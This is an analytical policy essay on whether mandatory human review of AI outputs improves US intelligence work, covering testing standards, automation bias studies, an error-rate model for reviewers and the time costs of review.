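Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls his version "assured intelligence". He describes it in one of the two essays in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written after the June 2026 memorandum. He argues that the government depends on AI models it did not design and cannot replicate, so it needs its own means of deciding when to trust them. He wants each system to be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and "severable the moment it goes ...". He also wants Congress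 to write the assurance rules into law and pay for independent evaluation.

Nguyen does not discuss whether a person should approve each output, so he may not see assurance as a replacement for human review. But an agency could meet all his conditions without anyone reading a particular report before release.

Nguyen's emphasis on security addresses tampering that reviewers would probably miss. In *Securing Intelligence*, he argues that security failures in 2025 showed most organisations could not protect their AI effectively. If an intruder altered a translation model to make threats sound milder, an analyst who read only the English translation would have little reason to question it.

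### The four properties in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum requires AI systems to have four properties, which it defines roughly as follows:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The launcher detector might have to work on clear daylight images.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not intend, such as snow or a new camera.
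- Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An agency might want a drafting assistant to admit uncertainty rather than tell readers what they hope to hear.
- Controllability means that people can monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and correct it when necessary.

Controllability comes closest to human oversight, but a manager could satisfy it by watching weekly error rates. Nguyen calls the standard "precise", but it defines only the properties precisely, not how much of each a system needs. For example, a detector that finds six in ten launchers would count as reliable if the agency required only six in ten.

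The memorandum left such details to the DNI and the Defense Secretary, the latter acting through the NSA's director. They had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard test methods. A joint strategy for managing AI risks was due the same day. White House officials review both before publication. The test methods can be classified, so outsiders may never learn what a system must do to pass.

### How an agency would test the launcher detector

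The agency first needs a test set, a collection of images for which it knows the right answers. It should keep the images from the developers, because a model can do well on images it has already seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

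Suppose 200 of 10,000 test images contain a launcher. The software flags 225 images and is right about 180 of them. It has found 90 percent of the launchers, but one flag in five is false.

Whether that is good enough depends on the use. If analysts use the flags only to decide which images to open first, a false one wastes a minute. If flagged sites go onto a target list, one false flag in five is far too many. The agency could make the software flag only the images it scores most confidently, but it would then miss more launchers. The agency therefore needs separate limits on false flags and missed launchers for each use.

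After release, the agency has to watch for drift, a change in performance as conditions diverge from those in the test. Crews may start covering launchers with netting, or a new satellite may produce slightly different images. A sudden fall in the number of flags is a warning sign, but it could also mean that the launchers have left, so someone has to look at the images.

Sampled audits can estimate a system's error rate with little expert time. If experts check 400 randomly chosen flags and find 20 false ones, the share of all flags that are false is probably between 3 and 8 percent. The estimate is about as good for a million flags as for ten thousand, so auditing remains practical when there is too much output for reviewers to check every item.

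Missed launchers are harder to measure. If one unflagged image in 5,000 contains a launcher, a sample of 400 will probably contain none. The agency can instead slip images of known launchers into the stream and count how many the software finds. Testing and auditing have a clear advantage here over an approval rule, which does not cover missed launchers.

When the detector's performance falls below a limit, the agency must withdraw it from that use or require human approval until engineers fix it. The agency must also find the reports that relied on the bad flags. It should decide in advance who can order a withdrawal, because a manager whose team depends on the software will be tempted to delay. ICD 505 requires audits but sets no such limits.

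The NGA has tried part of this approach. NGA (2024) announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models that analyse images and other geospatial data. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency hoped to set a new government standard for judging whether computer vision models were robust and reliable. Accreditation examines how a model was developed and tested. This is useful, but a sound test procedure does not guarantee a good score, and a model that was accurate at accreditation can become less accurate later.

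*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in a newer, voluntary programme for testing companies' models. General tests would not show how well a model translates a particular agency's intercepts, so each agency would still need its own tests.

Those tests need specialists. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an Agriculture Department official's view that staff cuts have made human review impractical. But testing and auditing can also be short-staffed. In October 2026 GAO found workforce problems in the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI, when the department reported 378 uses of AI. The oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).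 Individual services and agencies do much of the work themselves, so the central office's vacancies don't show how much testing takes place.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

The strongest academic criticism of mandatory human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies. Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

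Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor detective work rather than the software, much as the Navy blamed the crew of the USS John S. McCain.

Green wants agencies to justify human oversight rather than abolish it, and he proposes a two-stage process. First, an agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, considering how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency proposes human oversight, it must also produce evidence that it works. Second, the public reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency cannot adopt the algorithm without approval.

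For the launcher detector, the NGA would have to test the analysts along with the software. It could mix known errors into their queue and measure how many they caught at their normal working speed. The speed matters because overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Green told the Financial Times in an interview summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

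The public stage of Green's proposal is difficult for secret work because publishing the detector's weaknesses would show other countries how to hide launchers. The congressional intelligence committees could review the evidence in private, though that would be much less democratic than public review.

His criticism also applies to assurance. A manager can deflect blame with an accreditation certificate as easily as with a reviewer's signature, especially if the agency wrote the test, set the pass mark and kept the results secret. In the essay paired with Nguyen's, Michael Horowitz warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. A rule requiring an agency to withdraw software it wants to keep would depend on the same respect.

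### When nobody knows the right answer

This testing assumes that somebody knows the right answer, which researchers call the ground truth. Even for images, the answer often comes from experienced analysts, and a good decoy may have fooled them too. But the agency can usually improve on their answer by taking another picture or waiting for a human source to visit the site.

A judgment about why a foreign leader moved the launchers is much harder to score. The leader may have meant to attack, to bluff, or to keep both options open. If Washington issues a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have worked, or the leader may never have planned to attack. Archives might reveal the leader's intent decades later, after the agency has replaced the model.

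Agencies can turn some of these judgments into questions with clear answers, such as whether the country will attack within six months. But van Gelder (2019), in *How to track and share forecasting performance*, acknowledges the objection that this conversion loses too much information. A policymaker deciding what to offer the leader needs to know what the leader wants, and a probability of attack conveys only part of that.

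Vague wording adds to the problem. cyberwar.nl's *Reading notes on ‘Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis’* (2013) quotes the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin's point that words such as "probably" make accuracy hard to assess, though removing them would misrepresent what the analyst believed. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a partial solution, in which readers assign a probability to each vaguely worded forecast so researchers can score it.

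### What an agency can test instead

An agency can test whether an AI summary is faithful to its sources without knowing whether the sources are right. Testers give the system a set of reports and check every claim in the summary against them. They count invented claims, important omissions and omitted doubts, such as when a source said that launchers "may" have arrived but the summary states that they have. The Belfer Center examined whether AI could meet the rules for human analysts, using the ICD 203 standard on separating intelligence from assumptions.

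An agency can check whether a system's forecasts are calibrated once the outcomes are known. If a calibrated system gives a probability of 80 percent to each of a hundred events, about eighty should happen. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a system could achieve it by giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which the events happen. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score reflects both qualities by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

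Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made over about six years, and found that both calibration and discrimination were high. One forecast, quoted in Policy Options, gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the study but cautioned against comparing its results with earlier research on other experts, because the questions may have differed in difficulty. An agency comparing AI with analysts should therefore give both the same questions. It should also choose questions whose answers the model could not have seen in training.

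US agencies may have no record of human analysts' accuracy to compare AI systems against. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that the agencies did not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reported the same of most intelligence organisations. This may be partly because they prefer to have colleagues critique the analysis. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, warned that experts who rely only on such critiques often learn the wrong lessons. This is a problem for supporters of human review, because their reviewers would often be critiquing AI analysis in much the same way.

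Agencies also have a political reason to measure their accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argued that agreed measures of accuracy could help agencies escape a cycle of blame in which they respond to each failure with symbolic reforms. A new, untested approval step could easily become one of those reforms.

Consistency is easier to test, because the testers don't need to know what eventually happened. They can reorder the reports, reword the question or remove an irrelevant document, and the conclusion should stay the same. If they remove the only report of fuelling, the estimated chance of a launch should fall. The system should also never give an attack within three months a higher probability than an attack within six. But a system can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the leader.

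The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes keeping a searchable log of the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. An auditor could use it to see whether anyone had considered a bluff. If a language model writes the log, though, its account may be plausible but have little to do with how the conclusion was reached.

### What supporters of human review can accept

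Supporters of mandatory review can accept nearly all of this testing. The Pentagon directive they cite as a model already requires tests before and after deployment, and reviewers will do a better job if they know where a detector tends to fail. Supporters can also accept Green's demand for evidence about the human role.

They would reject the idea that good average performance justifies acting on an individual output. Suppose software screens a million travellers, of whom 100 have links to a terrorist group. It finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others, so its list contains about 1,000 innocent people along with the 90 who have links. An audit would confirm that the software was working as expected, but it wouldn't show which people on the list were innocent.

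Reviewers could feasibly check about 1,090 names before adding them to a watchlist, but not a million travellers. Testing can therefore show where human review would help most. The agency would still have to show that its reviewers could tell the innocent travellers from the others.

Supporters would also object that the tests are weakest on judgments about intentions, where a mistake can affect a decision to go to war. An experienced analyst might notice that the AI had ignored a leader's domestic troubles, even if no test set contained the answer. That is a good reason to have someone read the analysis, but without a known answer, it is also hard to prove that the analyst's correction improved it.

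## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

No public experiment appears to have measured how often US intelligence analysts catch mistakes in AI output. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which army cadets identified aircraft with an AI adviser, and others in which doctors checked text written by a language model. The results vary widely. In one study, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but in a different kind of task, reviewers removed almost nine in ten serious errors.

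Reviewers can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is right. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice, for instance by reporting a launcher when the software has mislabelled a lorry, and to overlook things the machine did not flag. As an example of algorithm aversion, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

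A rule that makes someone check every output targets automation bias, but it also gives people more chances to overrule software that was right.

### Doctors checking what AI wrote

In the newest trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six written cases to diagnose. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put a clinically serious error into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. The second group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings probably helped, but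 with so few doctors the gain could be anywhere from trivial to large.

An earlier trial by the same group, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors when they could choose whether to use AI. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received sound suggestions from an older model, GPT-4o, and others received suggestions containing serious errors. About 70 percent chose to consult the model, and the doctors who received flawed advice scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician. All of the doctors were free to ignore the AI, much as analysts are under ICD 505.

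Both trials scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning, whereas Biro and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that got through. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The sample is tiny, but the task closely resembles approving an AI draft of an intelligence report.

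Reviewers did much better with transcripts. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. People may have caught so many because a misheard word often looks odd on the page. The paper warns that omissions are harder to spot. The same would be true for an analyst reading an AI summary or translation.

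The experiment most similar to checking a launcher detector is an older one that used mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These specialists had the image in front of them, so an analyst who opens the photograph may still accept a wrong label.

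According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to AI when an answer is harder to check. It cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any help.

### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

The most relevant military experiment took place at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, cadets usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education,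 who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to verify the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

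Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials respectively. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. About half of the cadets' 516 trials should have carried correct advice, so the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems more likely to include cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

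It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They had training in AI and in high-stakes decisions, and they scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, close to chance. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers at a selective academy, so the study can't show that training caused the difference.

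The cadets also paid attention to evidence about the adviser. They switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. An agency might therefore get better judgments from reviewers if it tests its detector and gives them the results, provided that the tests match the images they are checking.

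In the earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and measured how often people changed their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz is the former official who presented the 2023 weapons directive. People who knew least about AI changed their answers on its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with a little more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People also switched more often when the task was harder.

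Changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible, so switching alone does not show automation bias. The 2026 study improved on this measure by separating good advice from bad. It also undermined the first survey's assumption that the public would perform this task much as military personnel would. However, it did not confirm the pattern for knowledge of AI, because a person's background in AI did not significantly predict following wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether that person was a cadet.

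### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A review mandate is based on the assumption that a person checking an AI system will do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption against 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

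The average combines gains and losses, which depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time when detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

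On that evidence, an image analyst who is more accurate than the launcher detector should probably make the final decision on its flags. Giving that decision to a tired or junior reviewer who is worse than the detector could make the database less accurate.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone at decisions, where people chose from fixed options, and somewhat better at creating things such as text or images, though that gain could have been due to chance. Writing a report with an AI assistant counts as creative work, but approving or rejecting a flag is a decision, so mandatory review would add people to the kind of task where they have helped least on average.

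Most of the experiments predate the spread of today's language models, and their results differed widely. They also covered only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone. But later research on language models has found a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six cases and randomly chose some of them to have access to a language model. Doctors with access scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so the doctors with access gained little of its advantage.

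More recent trials are a little more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors receive AI training or when the software is built into how they work together. These findings are about getting more from good advice and don't show that doctors have become better at catching bad advice.

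### When the AI judges about as well as the reviewer

The value of human review depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, and AI has caught up with people in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

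Results still depend on which person and which AI are chosen. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasts to clients, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It has not found that language models equal its forecasters in client work, though it admits that its sample is small.

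Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds. These include conditional questions, which policymakers often need answered, such as how an American warning would change the chance that a country attacks its neighbour.

None of these contests tested people reviewing an AI's forecasts, but a simple calculation suggests what a reviewer as accurate as the AI could add. Suppose an AI system and an analyst each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those shared answers will be right. On the other 32 percent, each will be right half the time. If the agency always uses the analyst's answer when they disagree, its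 final answers will still be right only 80 percent of the time, but it will know from the disagreements which questions deserve more work.

The analyst and the AI would read many of the same reports, so they would make some of the same errors. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence that a conclusion is correct than if they had worked from separate sources, especially if the analyst saw the AI's answer first.

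For probability forecasts, the agency could average the AI's and the analyst's estimates instead of choosing one. Suppose the AI puts the chance of an attack at 90 percent and the analyst puts it at 50, for an average of 70. Using the Brier score, where lower is better, the average scores 0.09 if the attack happens, while the separate forecasts score 0.01 and 0.25, a mean of 0.13. If no attack happens, the average scores 0.49 and the mean of the separate scores is 0.53. The averaged forecast can never score worse than the mean of the two separate scores, though the better forecaster alone may still score better.

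A reviewer might also help in ways that forecasting contests don't measure. An analyst may know that a source has lied before, or notice that the AI relied on a report the agency has since withdrawn. These are stronger reasons to have someone check the evidence behind a forecast than to let that person replace the AI's number with a hunch. Knowing how accurate analysts' hunches are would help, but most agencies haven't tracked this.

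### How many errors a reviewer removes and adds

Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

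Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which is true when

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer corrects 70 percent of the software's errors and spoils 2 percent of its correct outputs. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the software is wrong more than about 2.8 percent of the time (0.02 divided by 0.72). Below that rate, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

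An AI with an error rate of 4 percent makes 400 errors in 10,000 reports. The reviewer misses 120 of them and adds 192 new ones, which reduces the total from 400 to 312. At an error rate of 2 percent, the AI makes 200 errors. The reviewer misses 60 and adds 196, which raises the total from 200 to 256.

If a reviewer corrects only a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, the software's error rate must be much higher, above about 5.7 percent, for the review to be useful.

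| AI errors in 10,000 reports | Left if the reviewer corrects 70% | Left if the reviewer corrects one-third |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 480 | 847 |
| 400 | 312 | 459 |
| 200 | 256 | 329 |

*Both columns assume that the reviewer wrongly changes 2 percent of correct reports.*

A second reviewer who works independently and makes mistakes at the same rates as the first would reduce the 312 errors only to 287. Further reviewers could never bring the number below 278, because each would also introduce errors into some correct reports.

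Stopping reviewers from changing correct outputs would help more. If they wrongly changed only 0.5 percent of correct outputs, the threshold would fall to 0.7 percent, and review would cut the 200 errors to 109. An agency could aim for this by requiring a reviewer to point to evidence before overruling the software, or by sending disagreements to another analyst.

The model uses a fixed catch rate for reviewers, but that rate probably falls as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer opens 49 sound reports for every faulty one, so their attention could easily slip. Better software could therefore make review less useful, both by leaving fewer errors to find and by making people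 worse at finding them.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose each of the 10,000 reports says that a launcher is at a certain place, and 200 of them are false. Review removes 140 false launchers and wrongly removes 196 real ones. This raises the total number of errors, but if the reports feed a strike list, a false launcher may mean that a missile hits a family's lorry. Review is worthwhile if leaving in a false launcher is more than 1.4 times as bad as removing a real one. For a system meant to warn of an attack, review could do more harm than good, because deleting a genuine warning might be the worst possible mistake.

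Under the model, review also suits the watchlist software, because more than nine in ten of the people it flagged were innocent. The software flagged about 1,000 innocent travellers and 90 who had links to a terrorist group. At the same assumed rates, a reviewer would clear about 700 of the innocent travellers and mistakenly drop about two of the 90. Even a fairly careless reviewer would reduce errors on such a list.

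### Ways to make checking better

How well people check depends partly on how the agency arranges the work. One promising method is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises the research, reports that it reduces over-reliance. In the launcher example, the analyst would label the bare photograph before the software showed its box and confidence score. All the West Point cadets answered before receiving advice, which may be one reason so few followed it when it was wrong.

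This method loses most of the labour savings the software was meant to provide. It would suit a short list of proposed targets or a random sample of ordinary flags. An analyst could not read a thousand reports before looking at an AI summary of them, but could read a few important ones first and note what the summary should contain.

Visible sources help reviewers more than explanations do. *Trusting the Tool* notes that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. A fluent explanation of why a shape in a photograph must be a launcher may persuade an analyst, but she can check the claim if the AI links to the photograph and shows an older picture of the same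 spot beside it.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, wants AI tools used for written reports to cite the original documents, mark the exact words they have taken from them, and keep facts apart from descriptions. In his example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy, the tool should report that the suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, not just that he drove "evasively". A reviewer can then consider other explanations, such as bad driving.

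The traffic light in Qazi's trial is cheaper than either method because software produces it. But the doctors who saw it also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two helped. The light would also stay green if all three models made the same mistake. AI reviewers may also have automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another program's assurances.

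An agency could plant errors, as Qazi and Biro both did, to measure how well its own reviewers catch them. It would need a fair number, because if reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. It would also have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before anyone used the analysis. The agency should include outputs it knows are correct too, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but these experiments used them only to measure performance.

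The evidence on training is mixed. The doctors in Qazi's earlier trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The cadets' training may have helped them, but nobody has shown that it did. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge relied on AI most, so a short general course might make analysts more confident without improving their judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. An image analyst, for example, could study a hundred of the detector's past mistakes, such as mistaking lorries for launchers in snow.

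Reviewers also need time to use any of this. People in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds, which is too little to compare photographs or read a source. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting an AI's reply to a patient than they would need to write one themselves. A reviewer with a daily quota would be tempted to approve the draft without correcting it.

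### From the laboratory to classified work

AI output in the experiments was wrong far more often than it should be in a working intelligence system. Errors appeared in half of the cases in Qazi's newer trial, in 30 percent of the radiologists' last 40 images, and in 22 percent of Biro's drafts. A reviewer at the NGA might see hundreds of correct detections between two wrong ones. If rare errors are harder to catch, intelligence reviewers could catch a smaller share of them than participants did in the experiments.

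On the other hand, people in an experiment have little to lose. An analyst who passes on an AI's false identification of a launcher may have to explain the error to a general, and ICD 505 makes staff accountable for such mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as the task and the interface.

In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found less sign of deference than the laboratory results would predict. It compared notes written by doctors with and without help from an AI chatbot. A classifier distinguished the two sets only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not show whether the doctors would have caught a chatbot's mistake. They could also examine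 and question the patient, whereas an analyst often has only the photograph or the intercept.

Most of these experiments also tested one person at a time, whereas several people review an intelligence report before it is finished. A colleague who knows the area might catch an error the first analyst missed, but only by looking at the evidence.

Two features of intelligence work probably make AI errors harder to catch. First, analysts often never find out whether a judgment about a leader's intentions was right, so they get little practice at telling good judgments from bad ones. Second, unlike radiologists, analysts face deliberate deception. A country that hides its launchers under netting and puts out decoys is trying to mislead both the software and the person checking it, so the two are more likely to be wrong together.

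GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 are also no longer the best models available, and newer systems may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to notice. To find out whether review helps, an agency would have to test its own analysts on its current software, using classified material and a realistic error rate. No US intelligence agency appears to have published such a test.

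## How much time human review costs

No US intelligence agency appears to have published how long its analysts take to check an AI output, or how long outputs wait to be checked. How much a delay matters depends mostly on the task. A two-minute delay is trivial in an assessment that takes two months, but it uses up a fifth of the ten minutes traditionally allowed for the most urgent warnings.

### Warnings that can't wait

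Agencies send their most urgent reports through a system called CRITIC. Under ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)* (ICD 190), they use it for threats that need the president's immediate attention, such as the outbreak of a major war or an attack on US forces.

President Eisenhower approved a time limit for these warnings in August 1958, the year after he learned of the Sputnik launch 24 hours late. A warning was supposed to reach him within ten minutes, according to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* and a declassified CIA document. ICD 190 sets no limit in minutes. The Department of Defense's *Critical Information Communications (CRITICOMM) System* (2014) gives CRITIC messages a priority that no other traffic can interrupt, but the public version is redacted and gives no time limit.

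The ten minutes began when someone recognised the information as critical, so they didn't include the time an analyst spent deciding whether a shape was a launcher. With AI, recognition could mean either the software's flag or an analyst's confirmation of it. If the ten minutes start at the flag, a two-minute check leaves eight for everything else. If they start at confirmation, the check uses none of them, but the president still hears two minutes later.

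The original system had human checks too. According to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, field staff decided which messages to send as critical, but headquarters in Washington kept the right to evaluate them before passing them to the White House. Even so, the average time from field reporter to reader in Washington fell from nine and a half hours to an hour or less by the end of the system's first year. Much of the gain came from better equipment and procedures. NSA engineers also worked on relays that would let a message cross the network "untouched by human hands", nearly the same words that Whitworth later used for the NGA's machine-generated reports. But the relays only sped up the delivery of messages that a person had already judged critical, while the NGA's software makes the judgment itself.

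A strict approval rule also conflicts with ICD 190, because the rule would hold back doubtful warnings and ICD 190 requires officials to resolve doubts in favour of sending them.

ICD 191, ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, shows that review can be mandatory even when a warning is urgent. An agency that learns of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim, whether or not that person is American. A senior officer must first confirm that the information is credible and specific, and a different officer should decide whether to waive the warning. The directive requires agencies to act "in a timely manner" but does not specify a number of hours. Congress has since called for "expeditious fulfilment" of the duty when Americans are threatened, in a provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*.

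If a threat is too imminent for the usual consultation with other agencies, the agency can warn the victim first and notify the others within five days. This exception waives prior consultation, which protects other agencies' interests, but doesn't explicitly waive the senior officer's check.

### Strikes and long-range estimates

Military operations vary widely in how much delay they can tolerate. The military plans its daily air sorties over 72 hours, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. A reviewer could easily spend half an hour studying a photograph within that schedule, but not when a mobile launcher will drive away in ten minutes.

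Checking the final targets may take less work than the pace of a war suggests. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or more than one every 90 seconds. But spending two minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of work, or roughly four eight-hour shifts, and analysts could have checked many of the fixed targets before the war began.

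Army leaders want to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). At that rate, a targeting cell of 20 people would have only 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

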